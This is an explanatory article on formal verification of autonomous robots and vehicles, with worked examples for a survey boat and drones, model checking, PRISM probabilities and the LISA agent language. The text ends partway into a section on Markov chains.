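# Verifying autonomous robots and vehicles, and the case for simpler controllers

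## What it means to verify an autonomous robot or vehicle

An autonomous robot or vehicle, such as a driverless car, survey drone or unmanned boat, chooses at least some of its own actions while it works. Verifying one means showing that its behaviour meets a precise statement of what it must and must not do. This is harder than verifying ordinary software because nobody can fully describe the machine's surroundings or list in advance every situation it will meet. Mathematical proof can cover whole classes of situations at once, but the work required grows steeply as the possible situations and choices multiply. Some engineers therefore propose simplifying the control software before verifying it.

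A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016) describes an unmanned boat that surveys two areas of sea, block by block. Surveying a block uses one unit of fuel in good weather and two in bad. The trip out from base and each crossing between the areas use one unit each. When the tank is almost empty, the boat has to return to base.

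The controller is the software that turns the boat's sensor readings into commands for its engine and rudder. An ordinary autopilot is a controller that follows a course somebody else has set. The survey boat's software also picks the next block and decides when to turn back, so it is an autonomous control agent, a controller that chooses its goals or plans as well as following commands. Engineers call the hull, the engine and the surrounding water the plant, and describe it with equations. The controller and plant form a closed loop because every command moves the boat, and the boat's new position and fuel level affect the next command. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must always, never or eventually do, such as "fuel never reaches zero away from base".

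### The layers of an autonomous system

Most autonomous machines divide the work among layers. Perception software converts raw data from sonar, cameras and the fuel gauge into statements such as "obstacle ahead" or "two units left". Decision-making software uses those statements to pick a goal, such as another block or the trip home. Motion control turns the goal into thrust and steering.

Any of these can fail while the others work. Perception can fail because the gauge reads high or the camera software misses a kayak. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, adds that a stored map becomes unreliable once the surroundings change. Developers often use machine learning for vision, and learned components are much harder to inspect than explicit rules. Decision making can fail even when the information is right, as when the boat starts another block with two units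 left and a squall arriving.

Motion control fails when the boat cannot carry out a sound decision, perhaps because a thruster has failed or weed is dragging on the hull. In *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis*, Mahesh, Paine and colleagues (2024) tested a small catamaran with thruster faults and extra drag on the Charles River near MIT. A controller that adapted to these disturbances reduced position error by 45 to 81 percent compared with a standard controller.

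The layers also suit different kinds of analysis. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, recommend real-world testing for the hardware, mathematical analysis and simulation for continuous control, and formal verification for the high-level choices. They reason that continuous motion ranges over a huge and possibly infinite set of values, whereas the decision layer usually works from yes-or-no alerts, such as whether the fuel has fallen below a threshold.

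### What each kind of evidence can establish

Testing means running the real boat on real water. If it returns from fifty trips, its owner knows only that it worked on those trips, in those weather conditions. Early tests can also endanger the people who run them, and they take time to set up.

Simulation replaces the boat and the water with software, so engineers can run thousands of trips, including some in storms too dangerous to risk a real boat. The simulated sea differs from the real one, and roboticists call this difference the reality gap. But even a crude simulation can be useful. Luckcuck cites work by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who used a low-fidelity simulator to reproduce 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. They already knew which bugs to look for, so the figure probably overstates how well simulation finds new ones.

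Foster, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) point out in *Towards Deductive Verification of Control Algorithms for Autonomous Marine Vehicles* that simulations and tests sample only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so for the most part they can only show that defects exist. In a 2018 survey of the field, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues judged testing and simulation alone to be insufficient evidence for certifying an autonomous robot.

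Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model or program meets its specification. A proof about the boat can cover every sequence of weather and every order of blocks that the model allows. It does not cover anything the model omits, so a proof that assumes a sound fuel tank does not apply to a boat whose tank leaks.

A runtime monitor is a program that watches the system in operation and raises an alarm or takes over when a condition fails. It checks the current run, and must predict what comes next to act in time. In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor in a laboratory pool, on a model tugboat that had to avoid a model drillship. The monitor predicted the range of positions the drillship could reach over the next 2.5 seconds and triggered an evasive turn as soon as that range allowed a dangerous encounter. It detected all eight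 head-on encounters in waves, and the tug had no collisions. A monitor that predicted only a single path missed two of eight such encounters, and the tug collided in three. These are small numbers, but the gap was widest in waves, where a single prediction is least reliable.

Verification checks the boat against its specification, while validation checks it against what its owner wants. Luckcuck repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version, in which verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" A boat that never leaves harbour satisfies the specification "fuel never reaches zero away from base", so it passes verification, but it fails validation because its owner wanted a survey.

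Certification is a formal decision by an authority or accredited body that the boat meets the rules for its use. It shows that someone with the power to refuse has accepted the existing evidence about the boat. Developers often present this evidence as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Model checking on six states

Model checking automatically explores every reachable state of a model to test whether it meets a specification. In a simplified version of the boat example, there is one survey area, the tank holds four units of fuel, and the trip home uses one unit. Each state consists of the boat's location and its remaining fuel. The controller keeps the boat surveying until one unit remains, then sends it home.

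| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 4 units | Leave for the survey area | Area, 3 units |
| Area, 3 units | Survey a block | Area, 2 units (good weather) or area, 1 unit (bad weather) |
| Area, 2 units | Survey a block | Area, 1 unit (good weather) or area, 0 units (bad weather) |
| Area, 1 unit | Go home | Base, 0 units |
| Area, 0 units | None: the boat is adrift | None |
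| Base, 0 units | Refuel | Base, 4 units |

The moves in the last column are the model's transitions. Two of the states have two possible successors, and the model gives no probabilities for them. Computer scientists call this non-determinism, and it means the checker must consider both kinds of weather every time.

The specification is written as G ¬(place = area ∧ fuel = 0) in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. G means "always" and ¬ means "not". The checker starts at base with four units of fuel, confirms that this state is acceptable, and adds the next state to a list of states to visit. From the state with three units, it adds two more states, one with two units left and one with one unit left. From the state with two units, it reaches the state with one unit, which is already on the list and doesn't need a second visit. It also reaches a state with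 zero units in the survey area, which violates the formula.

Because the checker records how it first reached each state, it can trace the path back and print a counterexample:

1. The boat is at base with four units.
2. It arrives in the survey area with three.
3. It surveys a block in good weather and has two left.
4. It surveys another block in bad weather and has none.

The trace shows that bad weather uses two units of fuel at a time, so the fuel can drop from two to zero without ever being at one, and the rule for going home never applies. If the designer changes the rule so that the boat turns back at two units, the checker can run again. This time it checks every reachable state without finding the boat adrift, which proves that the boat never ends up adrift in this model. However, the boat now surveys only one block per trip, where it could sometimes have surveyed two under the old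 rule.

Some tools check a hand-written model like this one. Fisher and colleagues check the decision-making program itself. They run it in a modified Java virtual machine that explores all its executions and returns any that breaks the specification. With both methods, the number of states grows exponentially as designers add variables or parallel activities, which is called state explosion.

### Theorem proving and reachability analysis

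Theorem proving replaces the search with a logical argument that a computer checks. It suits quantities such as speed and heading, which can take infinitely many values, so a search cannot check every state. Foster and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle on a model of the C-Worker 5, a real survey boat, with an autopilot and a safety controller above it. In one theorem, they proved that when the boat is heading for its next waypoint in normal mode and an obstacle is within a set distance, the safety controller always switches to a cautious mode and lowers the target speed. The result is preliminary because the model treats the boat as a single point, omits crosswind and water resistance, and leaves the evasive manoeuvre unspecified.

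Reachability analysis computes the reachable set, which is all the states a system can get into from its permitted starting states, usually within a fixed time. The engineer then checks whether that set overlaps an unsafe region, such as the water around a moored ship that a boat must avoid. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes the same check for a car that must stay in its lane. Tools often compute an over-approximation, a set that contains everything the real system can do and possibly more. If this larger set avoids the unsafe region, the real system does too, but an overlap may be a false alarm. Mahesh and colleagues note that allowing for every disturbance on a long voyage would make the set too large to be useful. Their system estimates the current disturbance from recent motion and recomputes the set as the boat moves, so the guarantee depends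 on the accuracy of that estimate.

### Adding probabilities

The six-state model includes bad weather as a possibility but doesn't give its probability. A Markov chain adds probabilities. It consists of a set of states, a starting state and a table P, in which P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′. Each row of the table adds up to 1, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present one.

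Izzo and colleagues set the chance of bad weather at 0.1 in their sample code. Under the original rule of turning back at one unit, the boat goes adrift if the first block has good weather and the second has bad, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per trip. Over ten trips, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 0.61.

A Markov decision process is a Markov chain with choices. In each state one or more choices are available, and each has its own probabilities for the next state. For the boat, the designer can leave open what it does with two units left:

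| Outcome of one trip | Survey again at two units | Turn back at two units |
|---|---|---|
| Home with two blocks surveyed | 0.81 | 0 |
| Home with one block surveyed | 0.10 | 1 |
| Adrift | 0.09 | 0 |

When the choice is left open, the boat's chance of going adrift ranges from 0 to 0.09, depending on how the controller chooses. PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, computes such minimum and maximum probabilities automatically. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, explain that the same technique can also produce the best strategy, meaning the choices that give the most favourable probability.

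Users query PRISM with short formulas. For example, P=? [F≤100 mission_complete] means "what is the probability of completing the mission within 100 steps?" The F stands for "at some point in the future", and a step is one transition of the model, which need not correspond to a fixed length of time. For a Markov decision process, users write Pmin=? or Pmax=? to get the lowest or highest probability over all choices.

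Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, ran the minimum version of this query on a model of a mine-hunting boat. The model, a Markov decision process, left open only whether the boat goes back for missed spots at once or at the end of the mission. Whichever it does, the boat in the model has at least a 0.6357 probability of finishing within 100 steps. A Markov chain version, with extra conditions that settled the decision, gave 0.6389. The remaining 36 percent or so includes missions that would finish after step 100, so not all of it is failure. Both figures depend on the designers' inputs, including a 0.6 chance that human operators tell the boat to continue when consulted in heavy seas.

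The gap between minimum and maximum can be wider, and it can come from approximations in the model rather than the machine's own choices. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) gives a success probability between 0.6787 and 0.7610 for a drone that must find and deliver objects within a time limit. The modellers rounded the duration of each action both down and up to whole numbers and allowed either value. Their model had about 116 million states.

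Such models often cover fuel and battery limits. *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics* (2019) uses PRISM to compute the probability that an inspection robot completes its mission without running out of battery. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a Markov chain for another inspection robot, with a battery level from 0 to 100 and separate end states for entering a forbidden zone and for aborting on low battery.

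Another kind of query returns an average quantity instead of a probability. *Formal Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System* (2023) reports the minimum and maximum expected energy that an underwater vehicle needs for its mission, so that operators launch it only with enough battery. The maximum assumes the worst choices but still averages over chance events. A battery with just that much energy could still run out during a mission, so an operator who wants to bound that risk also needs the probability query.

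### Which methods researchers use

In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, a structured survey from September 2025, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues counted how often researchers apply each of these methods. They searched three sources for work from 2007 to 2024, started with 20,764 results and kept 181 papers. Some papers appear in more than one row of their count.

| Approach | Papers |
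|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Runtime verification (monitors) | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 18 |
| Formal plan synthesis | 17 |
| Formal control synthesis | 15 |
| Formal specification alone | 6 |
| Combinations of different formal methods | 31 |

The two synthesis rows refer to generating a plan or controller from the specification instead of writing one by hand and checking it afterwards. A total of 117 papers described the system with models made of states and transitions, like the boat's, and 90 papers stated the required properties in temporal logic.

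Model checking leads by a wide margin, but Azaiez and colleagues warn that their search terms explicitly named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving. The ranking among those three is therefore more reliable than any comparison with methods the search did not name.

The survey does not sort the papers by layer, so it does not show how much of this work concerns decisions and how much concerns perception or motion. It divides components only into learned and other software. In 31 of the 181 papers, researchers applied formal methods to at least one learned component. Such papers have become more common since 2018, though no year had more than six. Their mix of methods resembles that of the other papers, except that control synthesis is markedly more common. Azaiez and colleagues read this as support for the idea that navigation and control, as well as vision, increasingly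 rely on machine learning.

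## The argument that simpler controllers are easier to verify

The proposal to simplify a controller before verifying it is a response to state explosion, the main weakness of model checking. The authors who favour it each give part of the reasoning, and the following four premises are a reconstruction from several of them:

1. Strong assurance requires covering every behaviour that the specification concerns.
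2. The cost of that coverage rises steeply with the complexity of the controller.
3. Engineers can cut the complexity without losing what the task needs.
4. What they prove of the simple version holds of the machine that runs.

If all four premises are true, an engineer who needs strong assurance should simplify first and verify afterwards. But each can fail separately. The boat that never leaves harbour is easy to verify, but premise 3 fails for it. A six-state model of a complicated boat is also easy to check, but premise 4 fails if the model leaves out the behaviour that sinks the boat.

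### Why partial coverage is not enough

Fraser, Giaquinta and colleagues, in *Collaborative Models for Autonomous Systems Controller Synthesis*, describe Alice, a driverless vehicle that Caltech entered in a 2007 contest run by DARPA, the US military research agency. Its builders had tested it in thousands of hours of simulation and more than three thousand miles of field testing, but the organisers disqualified it because of a problem that none of these tests had revealed.

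Premise 1 does not require verifying everything a machine does. A proof that the boat meets a specification about fuel can ignore its navigation lights. Partial coverage is also very good at finding faults. A bounded model checker looks only for violations within a fixed number of steps from the start. In *Model Checking*, their 2007 Turing Award essay, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis mention a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells in which such a tool found a 37-step route to a bug in 69 seconds. When the tool finds nothing, however, a violation may still occur after more steps. Ruling that out requires a bound on how many steps it can take to get from one state to another, and that bound is hard to compute. An engineer who only wants to find bugs therefore has much less reason to simplify a controller than one who must show that there are none.

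### State explosion in numbers

Suppose the boat's software works with 20 beliefs, each either true or false, such as "the weather in area A is bad" or "fuel is low". Izzo and colleagues treat every subset of the possible beliefs as one state of the model, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, states. Each additional belief doubles that number.

An explicit-state checker, which lists states one by one as in the boat example, takes time proportional to the size of the model. Designers describe models with variables rather than lists of states, and as *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) explains, a running time that is linear in the states is exponential in the variables. The following table assumes a checker that handles a million states per second.

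| Yes-or-no beliefs | Combinations | Time to visit them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.15 billion billion | 36,500 years |

Verification time also depends on the length of the specification. For formulas like the boat's "always not adrift", it can grow exponentially with that length, but most specifications are short enough that the model's size matters more.

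Parallel processes multiply states in the same way. If each of n processes has m states, together they can have up to mⁿ. Four boats, each with six states, have up to 1,296 joint states, and ten have up to about 60 million.

These figures are upper limits, because some combinations never occur. If four of the 20 beliefs are about the boat's location, and exactly one of them is true at any time, they contribute four possibilities instead of 16. The total falls from 1,048,576 to 262,144.

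Fraser and colleagues used PRISM to find the quickest way for a drone to search a grid for hidden objects, including trips back to base to recharge.

| Grid | Objects | States | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 3,478 | 0.036 |
| 4 × 4 | 1 | 403,298 | 1.2 |
| 5 × 4 | 1 | 5,332,892 | 14.9 |
| 6 × 4 | 1 | 64,541,199 | 197 |
| 6 × 4 | 2 | 149,723,921 | 5,140 |

Each cell adds a yes-or-no variable that records whether the drone has searched it, so four extra cells could multiply the number of states by 16. The number actually grew by factors of about 13 and 12, even though the larger grids also came with a larger battery. Time rose roughly in proportion to the number of states until the last row, where 2.3 times as many states took 26 times as long.

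In these models the drone's route had not been decided, so PRISM had to explore every possible move. Checking a finished controller usually takes less computation. Fraser and colleagues also modelled a drone that follows a fixed path over a larger grid of 28 cells, and that model had only about 200,000 states for each placement of two objects. The drone's position on a fixed path already determines which cells it has searched, so the model needs no separate variable for each cell. The two models differ in other ways, and the fixed-path version needed a separate run for each of 378 placements. Even so, the difference in size suggests how much smaller a model can be when an engineer settles a choice in advance.

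Better algorithms help with many systems but not all, and Clarke and colleagues note that state explosion is provably unavoidable in the worst case. *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking* (2010) cites a result that model checking stays in the same class of very hard problems even if a computer can spend unlimited time analysing the model beforehand, as long as it stores only a reasonably small summary.

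### Which kind of complexity matters

Premise 2 refers to "complexity", which people measure in at least five ways: reachable states, unresolved choices, program length, neural network size and number of continuous variables. Which of two controllers is simpler often depends on the measure, and none of these measures reliably predicts how hard a controller is to verify.

The number of reachable states is a good predictor of how hard a system is to verify only for tools that list states individually. In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) represented whole sets of states with binary decision diagrams, which are compact charts of yes-or-no questions. With 20 true-or-false beliefs, the set "every state in which fuel is low" contains 524,288 states, but its diagram needs only one question. They checked models with more than 10²⁰ states this way, and Clarke and colleagues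 report that later refinements passed 10¹²⁰. The method works when the system has a regular structure that keeps the diagram small. Multiplication lacks such a structure, so the diagram for the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever order the questions come in.

A model is non-deterministic where it leaves choices unresolved. Resolving those choices often removes states, as fixing the drone's path did, but a modeller can also remove states by adding choices. For example, replacing a detailed weather simulation with an open choice between "good" and "bad" weather at every step makes the model much smaller but more non-deterministic.

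Program length can be even more misleading. A two-counter machine is a program that works on two whole numbers of unlimited size. It can add one to a number, subtract one, and jump to another instruction if a number is zero. In the 1960s the computer scientist Marvin Minsky showed that such machines can carry out any computation, given a suitable encoding of the input. So there is one small program of this kind for which no method can decide, for every pair of starting numbers, whether it halts. Real controllers have limited memory, which makes the question decidable for them in principle, but even two 32-bit counters have about 18 billion billion combinations of values.

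A lookup table, by contrast, can be a very large program and still be easy to check. Suppose the boat's designers list an action for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 beliefs. A computer can confirm within seconds that no row lists "survey another block" when fuel is low, because it checks each row separately and has no loops to follow. A specification about a whole voyage is harder to check, because the checker also needs a model of how the boat and the weather respond to each action.

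The size of a neural network is a similarly rough guide to how hard it is to verify. Checking networks is hard in general, but a large network that gives the same output for every input is trivial to verify. Continuous variables have to be divided into ranges before a search can cover them. Describing a drone's position, orientation and their rates of change takes 12 numbers, and dividing each into 100 ranges gives 10²⁴ cells. If the 12 variables did not affect each other, they could be checked as 12 separate problems of 100 cells each. When continuous variables interact with discrete decisions, some questions have no general method of solution, even for small systems.

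Premise 2 is therefore sound when a designer removes variables or settles choices, but much less so when the designer only shortens the code. In his part of the essay by Clarke and colleagues, Sifakis proposes looking for "verifiability" conditions, which are features of a system that make a particular property easy to check. His example is deadlock, in which components wait for each other forever. A tool called D-Finder first checks that no component can deadlock on its own. If the diagram of which components interact also contains no loops, the whole system is free of deadlock, and the tool never has to build the joint states. Sifakis doubts that a general theory of this kind would be practical and recommends studying particular properties and architectures instead.

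### Whether the task survives the simplification

The drone experiments contain evidence for and against premise 3. In one, Fraser and colleagues compared a simple rule, "recharge when the battery is low", with a strategy that could recharge at any time during the search. Across six layouts, the freer strategy cut the expected mission time by 39 to 60 percent and raised the probability of success by about two percentage points. It tended to recharge when the drone was already close to base. The comparison is biased towards the freer strategy, because PRISM computed it for objects in known positions, which a real search drone would not have. Even so, the simple rule probably performs somewhat worse.

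In another experiment, the drone could also switch its sensors between high and low power. On the 4 × 4 grid with one object, this extra choice raised the number of states from 403,298 to 27,587,864 and shortened the expected mission from 24 time units to 20.5. The researchers then tried a fixed rule that uses low power whenever the drone crosses a cell it has already searched or returns to base. They got the same results, but could confirm this only by solving the large model first.

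Some tasks, such as recognising a kayak in a camera image, are hard to simplify in this way. Luckcuck points out that explicit rules take effort to write and that some problems do not fit them.

A more general objection comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications* (1991), a reprint of a paper from 1958, W. Ross Ashby considered what his law of requisite variety implies for the control of complex systems. The law concerns a controller that must keep some important quantity steady while disturbances push it around. If it responds in the same way to two different disturbances, the results will differ, so perfect control needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the formula

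V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V is variety, which can be measured in bits (16 possibilities are 4 bits). E is the set of outcomes, D the disturbances, and R the controller's responses. K is buffering, the variety that passive parts absorb without any decision, as a heavy keel absorbs small waves. If the law applies, a controller with too few responses will fail at a sufficiently varied task, no matter how easy the controller is to verify.

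One reply is that safety usually depends on less of this variety than performance does. Suppose a current can push a boat in any of 16 directions. If the boat must stay on one exact spot, it needs 16 thruster settings. If the specification only forbids drifting onto a reef to the east, it may be enough to thrust west when the current has any eastward component and otherwise do nothing. The 16 directions are 4 bits of variety and the two responses are 1 bit, so without buffering the formula gives at least 4 − 1 = 3 bits of variety in the outcomes. The boat will therefore end up in at least eight places, depending on the current, but the specification permits all of them as long as none is on the reef.

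This reply is weaker in a narrow channel with rocks on both sides and other boats moving through it, where staying safe may take nearly as many different responses as sailing well. A designer has to establish how much variety a given safety property needs, rather than assume it needs little.

The objection also concerns only the number of distinct responses, which is another measure of complexity. A one-line rule, "thrust against the current with equal force", produces a different response for every current. A controller can therefore have all the variety Ashby's law requires and still be short and easy to analyse. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the concept "a limited tautology" that does not apply generally, and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to miss good options. On his view, the law does not refute premise 3, though it may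 be useful in particular control problems.

### From the simple version to the real machine

"The simple version" in premise 4 can mean two things. Engineers may build and install a simpler controller, so that the software they verify is the software that runs. Or they may keep the complex controller and verify a simplified model of it, in which case they must show that the proof also holds for the controller itself.

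For many properties, a theorem by Clarke, Grumberg and Long provides that second step. It applies when the simple model starts in the state that corresponds to the detailed system's starting state, has a counterpart for every move of the detailed system, and agrees with it on the facts that the property mentions. The simple model is then an over-approximation of the detailed system, and any property of the form "on every path" that holds in the simple model also holds in the detailed system.

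The survey boat is an example of this. After the designer's correction, it turns back at two units of fuel and has six reachable states: three in the survey area, with three, two or one units left, and three at base, with four, one or none. Merging each group of three leaves two states, "in the area with fuel" and "at base". In this merged model, the boat can either survey again or go home from the area, and no move leaves it adrift. Checking two states therefore proves that the boat never goes adrift in the six-state model.

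The same merger is too crude for other questions. Suppose the specification requires a surveying boat always to return eventually. The merged model fails because it does not represent the fuel running down, so the boat could survey forever. The six-state boat cannot do this, so the counterexample is spurious. Many tools automatically replay the counterexample on the detailed model and, if it is spurious, split the merged states and check again. Here they only need to separate three units of fuel from two or one.

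The theorem also does not cover claims that something is possible. For example, the merged boat can survey two blocks on one trip, which the corrected boat never does.

What to leave out thus depends on the property being checked. *Verification of the Socio-Technical Aspects of Voting* (2022), a study of Poland's 2020 postal vote, uses a method that removes chosen variables from models of the participants or merges them into new variables. The paper recommends choosing variables first to reduce the number of states and then to suit the property, so that the check gives a conclusive answer.

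All of this relates one model to another. Sifakis adds that the model must also be faithful to the physical system, in a way that somebody can check. When he wrote the award essay, engineers could generate exact models of digital hardware fairly easily, and could extract usable models from software with more effort. Nobody knew how to model systems that combine hardware and software faithfully at the same level of detail, he wrote. Robots are such systems, and they also operate in surroundings that no designer controls. Luckcuck considers the operating environment arguably the biggest external challenge, because of the reality gap. Installing a simpler controller closes the gap between the verified software and the running software, but it doesn't simplify the environment, such as the sea, in which the robot operates.

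### How strongly its advocates hold the position

In Luke Muehlhauser's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, a computer scientist then at the University of Liverpool, says that the aim is to keep the rational agent "as small as possible", because formal verification is resource-intensive and verifying very large agents is likely to be infeasible. A rational agent, in Fisher's work, has explicit reasons for its choices and should be able to explain them. He usually programs rational agents as BDI agents, in terms of beliefs, desires (options) and intentions (plans they are committed to).

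Muehlhauser thought a system of 200 logical rules might be easier to understand than a probabilistic network of 200 nodes, but he was less sure about 100,000 rules against 100,000 nodes. A user can at least query the network for its probabilities on a given subject, but may not be able to query the rules in the same way.

Fisher answered that high-level rules stay relatively transparent as their number increases, and that the problem is that proof methods scale badly. He also hoped that a logical language could express the same behaviour in 1,000 rules, or even 100, but he gave no example of such a reduction, which would be 100 to 1,000 times. Even if it is achievable, the number of rules alone does not determine how hard a controller is to verify. A thousand rules about 20 yes-or-no beliefs produce at most about a million belief states, whereas a hundred rules about 60 such beliefs could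 produce far too many to list.

Other parts of the interview also make the position look less secure. Fisher expected the high-level agent to become more complex as applications became more sophisticated, which would make it harder to keep small. In his designs, separate modules produce the plans and the agent chooses between them, so the machine still contains a complex planner that the proof about the agent does not cover. The specifications can also become more complex. He gave the example of proving that, with a probability of at least 80 percent, a robot believes it has received a request and intends to reply within 30 seconds. This combines probability, time, belief and intention, and he said that researchers had not yet studied such combinations in much detail. He thought industry was adopting designs with a separate decision module, but had only anecdotal evidence.

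Izzo and colleagues take a stronger line and cut down the agent's programming language itself to make verification easier. Luckcuck, more moderately, recommends designing systems with verification in mind from the start, and choosing an AI technique much as one would choose a person for the same job, by asking how its decisions could be checked and how far to trust the checks. He thinks autonomous components should ideally be verifiable, and that designers should limit the number that are hard to analyse. Where such a component is unavoidable, they should add protection around it, such as runtime checks. He also suggests concentrating formal methods on the most safety-critical components, so that developers need not formally verify the entire system.

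## An agent language cut down for verification

The cut-down language of Izzo and colleagues is part of the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA), a way of writing and running BDI agents. They designed it mainly to produce a smaller model than its predecessor did, and one that a program can generate automatically. They did the work at the University of Sheffield with support from the defence company Thales UK. Veres, Qu and Izzo presented an early version in a talk, *Runtime verification* (2015). Two papers followed in March and November 2016, and Izzo's doctoral thesis, *Verification-driven design and programming of autonomous robots* (2017), gave the fullest account.

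### The reasoning cycle in Jason

LISA's predecessor is Jason, a Java-based system for running agents written in a version of the BDI language AgentSpeak. A Jason program consists mainly of initial beliefs and a library of plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a context and a list of actions. An event is a change in the agent's beliefs, and the context is a condition that must be true for the plan to apply. For example, a mine-hunting boat might have a plan that starts when the boat finishes a block, if it missed some spots and the sea is calm enough. The boat then stops, generates waypoints for the missed spots, records that it is re-exploring, and drives on.

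Jason runs such plans in a loop called the reasoning cycle:

1. The agent updates its beliefs from its sensors and messages, and records each change as an event.
2. An event selection function picks one of the waiting events.
3. The agent finds every plan that this event triggers and whose context is true. A plan selection function picks one of them, and the agent commits to it. The plan is now an intention.
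4. An intention selection function picks one of the agent's current intentions, and the agent carries out the next action of that plan.

Suppose the sea turns rough in the same cycle as the boat finishes a block. Jason handles one event and leaves the other for a later cycle. If the boat is already committed to several plans, only one advances per cycle.

Izzo also lists a fourth function, which picks one incoming message per cycle. All four are Java code outside the agent program. The default versions are mostly first-in, first-out queues, but programmers can replace them. A model generated from the agent program alone has to allow every choice of event or intention, because the program doesn't determine which comes next. Modelling the queues as well would determine the choices, but each state would then have to record what is waiting and in what order.

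### What LISA changes

In each cycle, a LISA agent handles every new event and then advances every current plan by one action. The agent doesn't have to choose an event or an intention, so the model no longer needs to represent those choices. The plan selection function remains for when one event triggers several plans. Izzo argues that the other selection functions only decide the order in which the agent handles events and intentions, whereas plan selection discards the plans it does not pick, so it can change the outcome of the mission.

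But order can matter too. When all plans advance together, one plan may issue "go left" in the same cycle as another issues "go right". Izzo and colleagues suggest checking for such conflicts with a query:

Pmax=? [F (plan_2 = 1 & plan_4 = 2)]

This gives the maximum probability that plan 2 is ever at its first action, "go left", while plan 4 is at its second, "go right". Jason never issues two actions in one cycle, although two slow actions could still overlap. LISA therefore has fewer orderings to check, but its designers have to check more carefully for conflicting actions.

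LISA also drops the distinction between goals and beliefs. In Jason, a goal is a special note that triggers a plan and disappears when the plan is complete. A plan can set a goal partway through, which runs another plan inside it like a subroutine. In LISA, the programmer copies the inner plan's actions into the outer plan instead. This makes the translation simpler but the outer plan longer, which adds states.

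LISA also simplifies beliefs. A Jason agent can believe that the sea is rough, believe that it is not rough, or have no belief about it. LISA treats a missing belief as false. With 20 beliefs, this reduces the possible combinations from about 3.5 billion to about a million. A designer who needs "unknown" has to add a separate belief for it, which restores some of the lost expressiveness but adds more states.

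The agent recognises only a fixed list of messages from operators or other agents, because an unlimited set would make the model infinite. Software outside the reasoning program compares each message with the list and turns any unknown one into a single belief that an unknown message has arrived.

One change in LISA makes the language more powerful by letting if-then rules add or remove beliefs at the start of each cycle. Jason uses these rules only to check whether a plan applies. In LISA, for example, a rule can set an error belief whenever the boat is in drive mode and park mode at once. Izzo expects such rules to make plans fewer and shorter, and so reduce the number of states.

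### Why moving in step saves states

An agent might have five plans of three actions each. Each plan has four positions, because zero, one, two or three of its actions can be complete. If the agent advances one plan at a time in any order, the five plans can reach 4⁵ = 1,024 joint positions, and the agent can carry out the 15 actions in 168,168,000 different orders.

If all five plans start together and each advances by one action per cycle, they have always completed the same number of actions, so there are only four combined positions and one possible order.

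This saving depends on the plans never waiting. In both Jason and LISA, a plan pauses until the agent receives feedback on whether the plan's last action has finished. If one of the five plans can pause for an unpredictable time before any of its actions while the other four keep going, there are 10 joint positions instead of four. If all five can pause independently, all 1,024 joint positions are reachable again. Plans that start at different times also get out of step with each other.

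Robots spend much of their time waiting for physical actions to finish, so the comparison of 1,024 with four is the best case. LISA helps most when actions are quick or take a fixed number of cycles, because a fixed delay keeps the plans' relative positions predictable.

### From an agent program to a PRISM model

Izzo wrote a script that translates a LISA program into PRISM's input language in tens of milliseconds. It creates a variable for each belief and for the current position in each plan. Actions need no variables because the position in a plan already identifies the current action. Each reasoning cycle becomes two steps of the model, the first updating all the beliefs and the second all the plan positions.

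AJPF, a checker for programs in languages such as Gwendolen, has to execute an agent program to find its states, which is slow. Izzo's script avoids this stage by reading only the program's text, and PRISM then builds the states.

The designer has to supply probabilities for everything outside the program. For the outcome of an action, this means three numbers: a weight for that outcome, a typical delay μ and a spread σ, both in reasoning cycles. In one of Izzo's examples, the boat asks its operators for instructions. "Continue" has a weight of 0.6 and "abort" 0.4, with μ = 5 and σ = 2. The chance of a reply then rises in equal steps from cycle 3 to cycle 7:

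| Cycle after the request | Chance of a reply if none has come yet | Overall chance that the reply comes in this cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.320 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.288 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.154 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.038 |

The average delay is about 4.5 cycles, although Izzo describes μ as the average and the designer set it to 5. This small discrepancy would affect any query with a deadline. Izzo chose this distribution as a proof of concept and notes that others would work too.

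Cycles can be unevenly spaced in real time, so the probability of finishing within a given number of cycles does not translate directly into a probability of finishing within a given time.

### When a Markov chain is enough

The March and November papers disagree about whether a Markov chain can model every LISA agent or whether some need a Markov decision process.

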